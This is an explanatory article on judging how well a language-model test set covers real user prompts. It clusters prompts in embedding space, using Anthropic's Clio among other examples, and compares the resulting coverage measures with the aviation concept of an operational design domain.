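# Clustering prompts in embedding space to measure what a language model evaluation covers

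## Describing what people may ask a model

An evaluation of a language model consists of a set of prompts, the model's answers and a rule for judging those answers. The set usually contains hundreds or thousands of prompts, while a widely used model answers billions, on any subject its users raise. Developers, customers and regulators want to use the results to draw conclusions about how the model answers all of those prompts. To do that, someone has to state which untested prompts the tested ones represent.

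Engineers of other safety-critical systems deal with this problem by writing down the conditions of use in advance, in a description called the operational design domain. SAE J3016, a standard for automated driving, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", including limits of environment, geography and time of day (quoted in Ryan and McDermid, *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, 2024). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning, *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024), gives a fuller definition, in which the domain is a set of operating parameters with the range and distribution of each, and the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another.

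### Conditions cut into bins

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center applied this method to VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes near. Five variables describe an encounter: the relative altitude of the other aircraft, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the seconds left until they are closest, and the advice the system gave a moment earlier. The researchers divided the range of each variable into bins. Relative altitude, from 1,500 feet below to 1,500 feet above, became 100 bins of 30 feet, and time became 60 bins of one second. The five variables give 55,296,000 combinations. The simulated scenarios kept the other aircraft in level flight, and the earlier advice does not affect the geometry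 of an encounter, so the team reduced the other aircraft's vertical speed and the earlier advice to one bin each, which left 192,000 combinations.

Many of these cannot end in a near-collision. For example, an aircraft that climbs at no more than 3,200 feet a minute gains at most about 530 feet in ten seconds, so it cannot reach one flying 1,000 feet above it when the two are ten seconds from their closest point. The researchers removed all such combinations, along with those in which the two aircraft are already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416. A combination counts as covered if at least one recorded scenario falls into it. The team's existing simulation data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 combinations, or 2.62 percent. The low figure is unsurprising because nobody had collected the data with coverage in mind, but it shows that a large dataset can still have low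 coverage. The list of the 74,415 missing combinations is useful because an engineer can turn each one into a new scenario.

The method works because the attributes have names and known ranges, so their combinations form a finite list, from which those that violate the laws of motion are removed. It is limited to parameters with a natural order and leaves purely categorical ones for separate treatment. A covered bin proves only that someone tested there, not that the system behaved correctly.

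EASA asks for two properties of test data, and a data set can have one without the other. Completeness means that the data reach every part of the domain. Representativeness means that they occur in the proportions of the intended use. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measured the second property with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the share P(x) that each bin should have with the share Q(x) that it has in the data:

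D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The result is zero when the two agree, and the researchers treat 0.5 or more as a failure. In their data on vertical encounters, the time to the closest point filled all its bins and scored 0.0002. Relative altitude filled 89.65 percent of its bins but scored 1.04, because the data bunched within about 500 feet of level while the target spread much wider. The altitude failure is somewhat uncertain, because the researchers assumed the normal curve they used as the target, and the same data rated "good" on a second measure, Cramér's V. Either way, a grid can be nearly full and still have the wrong proportions.

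### Naming the attributes of a prompt

An evaluator could copy this procedure for a language model by choosing attributes of prompts, such as topic, language, length and task, and dividing each into categories. Three ordinary prompts show the difficulty:

- "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult?"
- "How much paracetamol can I take tonight if I've had six beers?"
- "My pharmacist said ten grams of paracetamol a day is fine, so how should I space the doses?"

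All three are short English questions about medicine, so they fall in the same cell of the grid, but they need different answers. The first needs a number. The question about the beers needs a warning about alcohol and the liver, which the user did not explicitly ask for. The one about the pharmacist contains a dangerous error, since ten grams is more than twice the usual daily maximum, and a model that draws up the schedule has failed. Forty prompts like the first would fill the cell without testing the other two kinds.

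The evaluator can add attributes, such as whether the user mentions a personal circumstance or whether the question contains a false premise, but each one multiplies the number of cells in the grid. Twenty topics, ten languages, four bands of length and eight tasks make 6,400 cells, and ten further yes-or-no attributes raise the total above 6.5 million. No physical law rules out the combinations that users will never type. The evaluator also cannot tell from the grid whether an eleventh attribute matters.

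EASA uses the word "novelty" for data that expose such an omission. These data lie inside the domain as the engineers described it, but would have fallen outside had the engineers included at least one parameter that they missed. The agency also concedes that named parameters may be "too shallow" for images, because nobody can codify every possible background. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a working group of aerospace, railway and car engineers, extends the point to text. It explains that showing a sample is representative requires comparing distributions in a space where positions carry meaning, and raw text does not come in such a space. It adds that nobody can demonstrate representativeness while the distribution of the population is unknown.

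One response is to keep the named attributes but limit the claim to a single application. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that without an operational design domain, the number of applications makes the risks of general models "intractable" to evaluate. Khlaaf's assessor therefore picks one application, such as health or law, and works through its hazards under fixed headings: the people involved, the part of the system where a hazard arises, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the organisation's assets. A model with many uses needs a separate assessment for each. The combinations still multiply, since the sample lists of 17 applications and 19 protected characteristics alone make 323 pairs. An assessor working on one application faces only a fraction of these, but the approach does little to reduce the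 work for a developer who sells a model for every use.

People can read, argue about and audit hand-named attributes, a strength that any replacement will struggle to match. A doctor who sees the entry "medicine, Spanish, user is a minor" can object that it omits pregnancy. EASA wants experts to review whether the parameters of a domain are correct and complete, including those with only a verbal definition, such as weather or season, and such a review requires the parameters to have names. Khlaaf wants assessors to consider every category, even where they see no risk at first. A regulator can likewise insist on tests for a small group of users, however rarely that group appears in the data.

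Against this, Ryan and McDermid argue that a domain described in human terms differs from the one a machine-learning component operates in, because the component receives arrays of numbers. They show an image classifier that mistook street art on a building for a bus. They think testing based only on the human description will produce false confidence, and they propose probing the component to find its actual domain. They report no experiment and say they are unsure how feasible the probing would be, so their paper gives a reason to distrust hand-named attributes but no working substitute.

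### A map drawn from the prompts themselves

The alternative is to let a large collection of real prompts supply the categories. It starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text so that similar texts lie close together. The list often runs to hundreds of numbers, few of which have a readable meaning on their own. Geometrically it is an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

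cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity multiplies two embeddings entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the two vectors' lengths, so only their directions matter. With toy embeddings of two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and score 0. Two embeddings that point in the same direction score 1. The embeddings usually come from a different model than the one being tested, so the resulting numerical map is not the tested model's own representation of its inputs.

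To describe what people may ask a model, researchers outside the AI companies mostly use public collections of chats. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, held between April and August 2023 on two websites, the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena. Users go to these sites to probe and compare models, according to *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026). For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected a million conversations with ChatGPT from users who gave their consent in return for free access. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyses a larger release of WildChat, which runs to July 2025.

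A cluster is a group of embedded texts that an algorithm puts together because they lie close to one another. Clusters of chats often look like topics. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing the chat collections WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, reports a cluster in WildChat of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and one in LMSYS-Chat-1M of conversations about chemistry. LMSYS-Chat-1M's compilers sorted users' first prompts into 20 clusters. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) reused these as a list of topics, but merged by hand those that were close in meaning and dropped several others that did not suit its purpose. Clustering thus produces categories without people having to invent them, though someone may still have to edit the results.

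A cluster contains only texts that were used in the clustering. A region is the part of embedding space belonging to one cluster, so new prompts can fall into it as well. One simple rule assigns each new prompt to the region whose cluster centre is nearest. Regions then serve the same purpose as the bins in the aircraft example. The evaluator embeds the test prompts, assigns each to a region and looks for regions that remain empty. Coverage is the share of regions, or of traffic, that the test set reaches under a stated rule. AI companies group conversations in a similar way to study how people use their products.

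This approach draws on stratified sampling, which divides a varied population into non-overlapping groups and takes a sample from each. Delseny and colleagues note that the dividing variable is often simple and categorical, such as age group or nationality. Here, an algorithm derives the variable from the texts.

Deployment traffic consists of the prompts and conversations that real users send to a released model. The prompt distribution describes what users may ask, by giving the probability that each possible prompt is the next one a model receives. At least the company that runs the model can observe its traffic, but the distribution can only be estimated, and it may change in the meantime. A public collection of prompts is less direct evidence of the distribution than traffic is, because it records what visitors to certain websites asked during certain months.

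### The coverage argument

A coverage claim is a statement that a model behaves acceptably over a range of prompts because tests covered that range. If the range consists of regions in embedding space, inferring future behaviour from test results requires four premises. Each premise rules out a different error, so evidence for one does not support the others.

1. *Another run would find the same regions.* Thirty feet of altitude are the same thirty feet tomorrow. Regions come out of a computation that depends on the embedding model, the algorithm, its settings and the sample of prompts, and often on a random starting point. If a second run drew quite different borders, a test set that reached every region of the first map might leave gaps in the second, and the coverage figure would describe one run of the software.

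2. *The model behaves alike throughout a region.* Tests touch a few points in a region, and the claim extends to all the others. Suppose that the three paracetamol prompts share a region, as their common vocabulary makes likely. A correct answer about the adult dose would then have to be good evidence that the model also corrects the user who misheard the pharmacist.

3. *Each region has enough tests.* A single scenario covers a bin in the aircraft example, which is sufficient to show that someone tested there. A claim about the failure rate, the probability of an unacceptable answer to a prompt drawn from a stated distribution, requires more. A model that fails on one prompt in ten still has about a 35 percent chance of passing ten independent tests without a single failure.

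4. *The recorded traffic stands for the prompts to come.* Past conversations determine where the regions lie and how much each of them weighs in the total. This is EASA's demand for representativeness with future use as the target, and it has to hold for users who have not yet arrived and for purposes that nobody has yet tried.

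## How prompts are grouped into regions

To group conversations into regions, an analyst first chooses which text to embed. An embedding model converts that text into vectors, which are sometimes reduced to fewer dimensions, and an algorithm clusters them. A language model, or sometimes a person, then describes each cluster in words, and a rule assigns new prompts to the clusters. Each step discards some information that later steps cannot recover.

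The best-documented example is Clio, a system Anthropic built to study how people use its model Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole procedure, including most of the instructions for the models that run it.

### Choosing the text

The simplest text to embed is the prompt as the user typed it. This leaves out the surrounding conversation, which is needed to understand a prompt like "make it shorter". Raw prompts may also group by wording when the analyst wants to group them by purpose. To avoid this, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, had a model write a short English description of each prompt's topic and embedded the descriptions. Their data came from 135,634 votes on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena.

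Another option is to embed the whole conversation, or as much of it as fits. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They embedded the first ten exchanges of each conversation and cut messages off at 5,000 characters, reasoning that users typically establish their task early. Such an embedding leaves out anything raised after the tenth exchange, and a conversation about several subjects still gets only one position. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) handles multiple subjects by having a model split each support chat into separate concerns before clustering. When two concerns in the same chat are nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, it keeps only one.

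Embedding whole conversations makes it harder for evaluators to place test prompts, which have no replies yet. The ten exchanges include the assistant's answers, so a conversation's position depends partly on what the model replied. The evaluator must either embed the prompt alone and compare it with finished conversations, or generate an answer first and embed the two together.

Clio embeds a short summary of each conversation. To produce the summary, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers one question about the conversation, such as what the user's overall request is, in at most two sentences. Anthropic calls each extracted attribute a facet. Some facets, such as the number of turns, need no model. The choice of question affects which conversations are close together. Two conversations may be close when the summaries describe the topic but far apart when they describe the user's style of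 prompting. *Urania* (2025), which presents a more formally private alternative to Clio, notes that the compilers of LMSYS-Chat-1M clustered the conversations first and then had a model summarise only the clusters.

To protect privacy, Clio's instructions forbid names, other proper nouns and personal details in the summary, but the two-sentence limit removes much more. All three paracetamol questions could be summarized as "the user asked about safe dosing of a painkiller", which would leave the six beers and the pharmacist's supposed advice out of the embedding. Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries by hand and judged 96 percent of them accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations sometimes omitted some of the user's requests. However, the reviewers judged whether a summary reflected the conversation, which it can do while omitting the one detail on which a correct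 answer depends.

### Embedding and reducing dimensions

Clio's embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, returns 768 numbers for each summary. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a Google model that returns 3,072, and scaled every embedding to length one. For two vectors a and b of length one, the squared straight-line distance depends only on their cosine similarity:

|a − b|² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

An algorithm that works with distances therefore groups such texts by cosine similarity. What the embedding model does not encode is lost here. If it gives almost the same numbers to "ten grams a day is fine" and "one gram a day is fine", no clustering algorithm can separate the two. (The vectors could also come from inside the model being tested, which changes what counts as similar.)

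Some analysts reduce the number of dimensions before clustering. *Mixed Data Clustering Survey and Challenges* (2025) describes DenseClus, a tool that does this with UMAP, which arranges points in fewer dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours close. UMAP cannot preserve every distance, so groups that end up side by side may have been far apart in the original space. Clio uses UMAP only to draw a two-dimensional map for analysts to browse, so it doesn't affect the clusters.

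### Three kinds of clustering

K-means is the most common algorithm in studies of chat data. The analyst sets the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm looks for k centres that minimise the total squared distance between the points and their centres:

J = Σ |x_i − μ_c(i)|²

Here x_i is the i-th embedding, c(i) is its cluster, and μ_c(i) is the centre of that cluster. The usual procedure, which Stuart Lloyd published in 1982, starts with k provisional centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the two steps until no point changes cluster. Neither step can increase J, so the procedure eventually ends. Different starting centres can lead to different solutions, some worse than others.

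The final centres divide the whole space, including the parts without any data. Every position belongs to the region of its nearest centre, so the borders between regions are flat and run halfway between neighbouring centres. The outermost regions have no outer border.

Density clustering finds crowded areas separated by sparse ones. In its basic form, DBSCAN, the analyst sets a radius and a minimum number of points. Points with enough others inside the radius are core points, other points close to a core point form the border of its cluster, and the rest are noise, which belongs to no cluster (*A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation*, 2026).

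One radius rarely suits both a crowded topic and a sparse one. HDBSCAN, the hierarchical version of DBSCAN, works through all radii instead. It links the points into a tree and gradually raises the density it requires, so that large clusters split and isolated points drop out as noise. It normally keeps the clusters that persist longest. The analyst sets a minimum cluster size instead of a radius. According to *Improving the open cluster census* (2020), which compares algorithms for finding star clusters, groups below the minimum become noise, and a larger minimum merges small groups but produces fewer false clusters.

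Agglomerative clustering starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one remains. The merges form a tree, which the analyst cuts at some height to obtain the clusters. The method compares pairs, which takes a lot of computation for large collections. The 88,958 Indian conversations in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data form almost four billion pairs. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella first ran k-means with k = 500 for each country, then merged the 500 centres, which form only 124,750 pairs.

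The three methods can give different results even for seven points on a line, such as points at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 24.

| Method | Clusters | The point at 24 |
|---|---|---|
| K-means, k = 2 | {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12, 24} | Joins the nearer group |
| Agglomerative (average distance), cut at two clusters | {0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12} and {24} | Forms a cluster of its own |
| HDBSCAN, minimum size 3 | {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12} | Belongs to no cluster |

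K-means puts the outlier at 24 in the right-hand group because this gives J = 130.75, compared with 154 if the outlier had its own cluster. Agglomerative clustering merges the two groups of three, leaving the outlier in its own cluster, because the groups are 10 apart on average while the outlier is 13 from the nearest group. Tests at 1 and 11 would fall in both clusters under k-means and HDBSCAN, but in only one of the two under agglomerative clustering. Under k-means, they would also count as covering the outlier, although the nearest test is 13 away from it.

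The outlier also changes which k-means region other prompts fall into. Without it, the right-hand centre would lie at 11 and the border at 6. The outlier moves the centre to 14.25 and the border to 7.625, so a new prompt at 7 falls in the left-hand region instead of the right-hand one.

Tamkin and colleagues tried other algorithms and settled on k-means, which they found worked "surprisingly well" on what they call "fundamentally a continuous manifold of conversation types", meaning that conversations don't come in separate clumps. If they are right, most borders between regions run through areas full of ordinary conversations, much as the border between two 30-foot altitude bins runs through ordinary flights. An engineer can justify the size of an altitude bin in feet, but the size of a region in embedding space has no such unit.

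### Setting the number of clusters

The number of clusters determines how fine the regions are and therefore what a coverage figure means. A set of 200 prompts may cover every region if there are 50, but at most 200 regions if there are 5,000.

Jung and colleagues tried six values of k from 100 to 600. Larger values gave more specific clusters but left fewer votes in each, so the scores of any two models overlapped more often. They chose 400 as a compromise. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cut their trees by eye, aiming for about 50 interpretable topics, and ended with 50 for India, 45 for Nigeria, 36 for Brazil and 53 for Pakistan. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of the standing instructions that developers give to models, aimed for 60 to 100 clusters with less than 15 percent of the data left as noise.

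In Clio, the number of clusters, k, grows with the size of the dataset and can reach many thousands. Anthropic withholds the exact values because someone running many accounts could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed by not forming its own cluster. As a result, outsiders cannot reproduce the regions or judge how fine they are. The only indication of cluster size is the paper's cost estimate, which assumes 100 conversations per cluster.

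The studies made all these choices for readability, statistical power or security. None chose k by checking whether a model's answers were equally good throughout each cluster, as an evaluator would need to do.

### Describing clusters and assigning new prompts

Clio names each cluster by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 outside summaries closest to its centre. The prompt calls for a description that fits the first group but not the second, and for a name that reflects most of the statements, "rather than reflecting only one or two". The name therefore omits minority uses, even though their conversations still count towards the cluster's size.

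Thousands of names are too many to read, so Clio builds a hierarchy. It embeds the names and descriptions, groups them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, and has Claude propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then removes duplicates, assigns every cluster to one of the broader categories, and renames each category according to what it has received. The process repeats until the top level is small enough. With L levels, the target number of categories shrinks by the same factor at each one:

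n_l / n_(l−1) = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

For example, a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 base clusters and ten top-level categories has a factor of 0.1, so its middle level has 100 categories. The team also tried HDBSCAN and agglomerative clustering for the hierarchy but found that they gave worse results.

People often correct the output of clustering. Jung and colleagues added 10 percent of their higher-level categories by hand and moved 13 percent of the clusters, because the automatic hierarchy mixed levels of abstraction. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) resolved overlaps between topics manually. These corrections make the categories easier to understand, but another team would presumably correct them differently.

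With k-means, the evaluator prepares a test prompt in the same way as the original data, including the same summary question, and assigns it to the region with the nearest centre. *ClusterFusion* (2025) instead uses a language model to choose a topic for each text from a fixed list, and repeats the request if the answer is not on the list. This method can use context that the embedding missed, but its regions have no geometric border to measure. Both methods record only the region's name, so a prompt at the edge counts the same as one at the centre.

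### How well Clio recovers known topics

Real conversations have no correct labels, so Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on artificial ones. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had a version of Claude generate narrower subcategories, prompts for each, and then full conversations. This produced 19,476 conversations spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio summarised them and formed base clusters without access to the categories. The team then had it assign each base cluster to the best-fitting of the 20 categories. This put 94 percent of the conversations in the correct category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7 percent in Georgian to 95.4 percent in English.

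The result is good evidence that summarising, embedding and clustering preserve broad topics in many languages. It is weaker evidence about the base clusters, which are the regions an evaluator would use, because a base cluster that mixes questions about mortgages with questions about share prices still counts as correct when both belong to financial planning. The test was also easier than real traffic in one respect, since the team generated each conversation from a single category, whereas real users change the subject. When Clio generated its own top-level categories, the team compared them with the originals by eye and found most of them sensible, but a large share of the questions about geopolitics ended up under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

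On a second set of 19,488 conversations in 18 harmful or unethical categories, the areas that matter most for safety testing, accuracy fell to 84 percent. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlap between categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which affected the summaries and the quality of the synthetic conversations.

A manual review supports the base clusters more directly. Reviewers checked whether conversations matched the names of their assigned clusters, covering 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters. The sample included both ordinary conversations and ones that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. On average, 3 percent of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. This figure concerns shared subject matter, not the quality of Claude's answers.

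Tamkin and colleagues estimate that the procedure costs $48.81 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices: $45.00 for the summaries, $3.75 for naming the clusters and $0.06 for the hierarchy. The $3.75 looks too low. The estimate assumes 1,000 clusters and summaries of 100 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Showing the model 100 summaries per cluster would take ten million tokens, but the estimate includes only one million. Correcting this adds $27, which keeps the cost per conversation below a tenth of a cent.

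### Uses too rare to appear

Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page explains that rare topics might be specific to individuals, and that a minimum keeps them from being exposed. Anthropic does not publish the minimum. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how an attacker might extract private information from Clio, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of one that Clio would remove.

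The same rule affects outside researchers. In a 2026 pilot called Anthropic Insights, Anthropic analysed about 250,000 conversations for each of three research groups, at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Captain Compliance's trade press article *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, the groups received names, counts and descriptions of clusters, but no conversations and no results below the minimum size. If the minimum were 50, a use that accounts for one conversation in 10,000 would appear about 25 times in such a sample and be left out of the results. On a service with ten million conversations a day, that use would occur a thousand times a day.

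Removing the minimum would not recover all rare uses. K-means places its centres where they most reduce the total squared distance, which favours large groups, so 25 unusual conversations will often end up in a bigger cluster whose name does not mention them. Jung and colleagues noted that repetitive prompts, by contrast, sometimes formed a cluster of their own. They found 205 near-identical copies of a question about how many r's there are in "strawberry".

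Anthropic does not apply the minimum sizes when it uses Clio to look for abuse. Used this way, Clio found a network of automated accounts generating keywords for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Clustering detects common patterns like this well, but Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour, even where a single case could have serious consequences.

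Removing small clusters can make a test set's coverage look better than it is. The list of regions then omits rare uses, so a test set can reach every region on the list without containing any of those uses. An evaluator who works with published clusters should at least find out what share of conversations the publisher removed.

### Dividing a space and bounding it

K-means assigns every possible prompt to a region, because its cells fill the entire embedding space. Even a string of random characters, or a question in a language that none of the original users spoke, has a nearest centre, and it counts as covered if the test set reached that centre's region. Clio's hierarchy, which groups clusters using words, also leaves nothing out, because its instructions require Claude to assign every cluster to one of the categories offered. An operational design domain, by contrast, excludes some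 conditions. If an aircraft flies higher than the domain allows, the engineers make no claim about how the system behaves there.

K-means therefore partitions a space without saying which parts of it the data support. For that, an evaluator needs a membership boundary. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, construct one from recorded operating conditions. They also work at the German Aerospace Center, and they treat each recorded condition x_i as an anchor. Around every anchor they place a kernel, a function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance:

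α_i(x) = exp( −½ (x − x_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (x − x_i) )

The matrix Σ_i sets the width of the kernel in each dimension. The affinity of a new condition x combines the contributions of all the anchors:

α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − α_i(x))

For example, if two anchors contribute 0.6 and 0.5, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Several moderately close anchors can together give a high affinity, but it never exceeds 1. A condition x belongs to the domain if its affinity α(x) is at least a threshold ζ.

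If each of the seven points on the line in the earlier example has a kernel of width 1, a new point at 1.5 has an affinity of 0.99. A point at 6, in the gap between the groups, has an affinity below 0.001, and a point at 60 has practically none, but k-means assigns both to a region without flagging them as unusual. The recorded outlier at 24 is inside the domain because every anchor has an affinity of 1 with itself, but it adds only a small, isolated area to the domain.

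Kernel width matters a great deal, so Christensen and colleagues derive it from the data. They set the maximum width by multiplying the median distance between an anchor and its nearest neighbour by √(ln N), where N is the number of anchors. For 1,000 anchors, the maximum is about 2.6 times the median distance. Isolated anchors get much narrower kernels. Beforehand, they also merge repeated records so that a condition does not get a larger domain because it occurs often. If they know of conditions that must stay outside, they shrink the kernels responsible until the affinity at those points is low enough.

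The analyst decides what share of valid conditions the boundary may wrongly exclude, then sets the threshold using a second, held-out group of records. If the share is 5 percent and there are 999 held-out records, the threshold is the 50th-lowest affinity among them. A future record from the same source falls below it with a probability of at most 5 percent, provided that the held-out and future records are statistically interchangeable. In simulations with the share set at 5 percent, the observed rate of wrongful exclusion stayed between 4.9 and 5.2 percent. The guarantee does not limit how many invalid conditions the boundary lets in.

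On VerticalCAS, the system from the grid example, Christensen and colleagues used 622,110 anchors and compared the resulting boundary with the known domain. More than 99 percent of the simulated conditions inside the boundary belonged to the domain. But with an exclusion budget of 10 percent, the boundary contained only 59 percent of the conditions it should have, and only 46 percent for a related system that handles horizontal manoeuvres. This shortfall does not violate the budget, which applies only to conditions like the recorded ones, and the records did not cover large parts of the domain. Where data are missing, a boundary of this kind tends to exclude conditions, whereas k-means extends the nearest region to include them.

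Christensen and colleagues validated the method on numerical parameters, not text, and their synthetic tests had between two and twelve dimensions. In five dimensions, a boundary with a fixed threshold of 0.5 admitted 86 percent of the points outside the true region, because the number of anchors within reach grows quickly with the number of dimensions and their small contributions add up. The threshold from held-out records kept out at least 93.6 percent of outside points in tests that included the five-dimensional region. The researchers suggest narrower kernels in higher dimensions but don't settle how to choose the width. An embedding with 768 dimensions has far more than they tried, so the method is at present a model of what a boundary for prompts should do, and someone would still have to show that it works in such an embedding. Even then, the boundary wouldn't establish that the prompts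 inside it are safe, because it includes any unsafe conditions that occur in the records, and a prompt that thousands of users have typed may still get a bad answer.

Studies of chat data sometimes use a cruder boundary. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found clusters without a coherent topic, they moved each conversation in them to another topic only if its similarity to that topic's centre exceeded a set minimum. Between 5 and 9 percent of the conversations in each country remained unassigned, typically because they were very short, off-topic, multilingual or full of code. They left these conversations out of the topic analysis, which is reasonable for a study of common uses. An evaluator has more reason to test them as a separate group, since people who mix languages or paste in code are ordinary users.

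## Measuring how much of real traffic a test set covers

Once an evaluator has a map of regions, every traffic and test prompt has a place on it. A coverage measure compares where the traffic prompts and test prompts fall on the map and returns a single number. Several measures are in use, and they can give very different numbers for the same test set.

### Four measures

Suppose the map has K regions. Region k receives a share w_k of the traffic and contains n_k tests, and the shares add up to 1. The expression 1[n_k ≥ 1] equals 1 if region k has at least one test and 0 otherwise.

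Region coverage is the share of regions with at least one test:

C_region = (1/K) Σ 1[n_k ≥ 1]

Traffic coverage adds up the traffic in those regions instead of counting them:

C_traffic = Σ w_k 1[n_k ≥ 1]

An evaluator who thinks that one test reveals too little about a region can require at least m tests before the region counts:

C_m = Σ w_k 1[n_k ≥ m]

Radius coverage needs no regions. The evaluator takes N traffic prompts, x_1 to x_N, and finds the share that lie within a set distance δ of some test t_j:

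C_δ = (1/N) Σ 1[min_j d(x_i, t_j) ≤ δ]

Here d is a distance between embeddings, often one minus the cosine similarity.

As an example, take a map with five regions and a test set of twelve prompts.

| Region | Share of traffic | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 9 |
| B | 25% | 3 |
| C | 15% | 0 |
| D | 8% | 0 |
| E | 2% | 0 |

Two of the five regions have tests, so region coverage is 40 percent. Those two regions receive 75 percent of the traffic, so traffic coverage is 75 percent. If a region needs at least five tests to count, only region A qualifies and traffic coverage drops to 50 percent.

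Region coverage gives E as much weight as A, which suits an evaluator who wants every kind of use tested, however rare. This measure resembles EASA's completeness requirement. Traffic coverage is more informative about the typical prompt, but it hardly depends on the small regions. Leaving out E lowers it by two percentage points, even if E consists of questions about drug doses.

Radius coverage counts a prompt as covered if there is a test within a set distance of it, regardless of region borders. Measures based on regions can count a test at the far end of a prompt's region but ignore a closer one just across the border. In the earlier example of seven points on a line, the tests at 1 and 11 are in different k-means regions, so both regions are covered, and region and traffic coverage are both 100 percent. With a radius of 2, the same tests cover six of the seven points and miss the outlier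 at 24.

The evaluator still has to choose the radius, and a good value for one embedding model may be useless for another. *Methodological Framework for Quantifying Semantic Test Coverage in RAG Systems* (Broestl, Struever and colleagues, 2025) reports meaningful thresholds from 0.15 to 0.8, depending on technical details and the use case. As cosine distances, these correspond to similarities of 0.85 and 0.2.

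One way to avoid the problem is to take the scale from the data. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), which compares simulated users with real ones, uses a score with no fixed radius. It averages the distance from each real user to the nearest simulated one, then from each simulated user to the nearest real one, and adds the two averages to get an error e. The score is 1 − e / (2 d_ref), or zero if that is negative, where d_ref reflects how much real users differ from one another. Measuring in both directions would also help with test sets. The average distance from traffic to tests grows when the tests lack a kind of prompt that users send, and the average from tests to traffic grows when the tests include prompts that nobody sends.

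### How the size of regions changes the figure

Suppose the evaluator decides that C, D and E are all "miscellaneous" and merges them. Two of the three resulting regions have tests, so region coverage rises from 40 to 67 percent without any new tests. Traffic coverage stays at 75 percent because the merged region still has no tests. But merging B with C, D and E would raise traffic coverage to 100 percent, because B's three tests would then count as covering all traffic outside A.

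Splitting regions, by contrast, can never raise traffic coverage. Suppose a region with traffic share w splits into two parts with shares a and b, where a + b = w. If the region had no tests, neither part has any, and the contribution stays at zero. If it had tests, the parts contribute a + b = w when both have tests, and only a or only b when one has none. The same holds if a region needs at least m tests to count as covered, because a part can't contain more tests than the whole. For example, if A splits into parts with 30 and 20 percent of traffic and all nine tests lie in the larger part, traffic coverage falls from 75 to 55 percent.

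At one extreme, a map with a single region gives any test set 100 percent coverage, even if it contains only one prompt. At the other, every distinct prompt has a region of its own, and traffic coverage is the share of traffic that repeats a test word for word, which is usually close to zero. An evaluator can therefore obtain almost any figure by choosing the number of regions, and a coverage figure published without its granularity has no meaning. (Region coverage is less predictable, since splitting a region whose parts both have tests raises it.)

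This rule applies when one map subdivides another. Running k-means again with a larger k redraws all the borders, so a new region may overlap several old ones. Traffic coverage usually falls as k grows, but it can rise between two runs.

A useful yardstick is the coverage that an equally large random sample of traffic would reach on the same map. For a sample of n prompts, the expected traffic coverage is:

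E[C_traffic] = Σ w_k (1 − (1 − w_k)^n)

With the five regions above and n = 12, this comes to 93 percent. The actual test set covers 75 percent, well below the average for twelve randomly chosen prompts. The comparison also depends less on how finely the map is divided, because a coarse map raises both figures and a fine one lowers both. The random sample isn't necessarily the better test set, since an evaluator may have good reasons to concentrate on A and B.

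### Coverage of documents in retrieval systems

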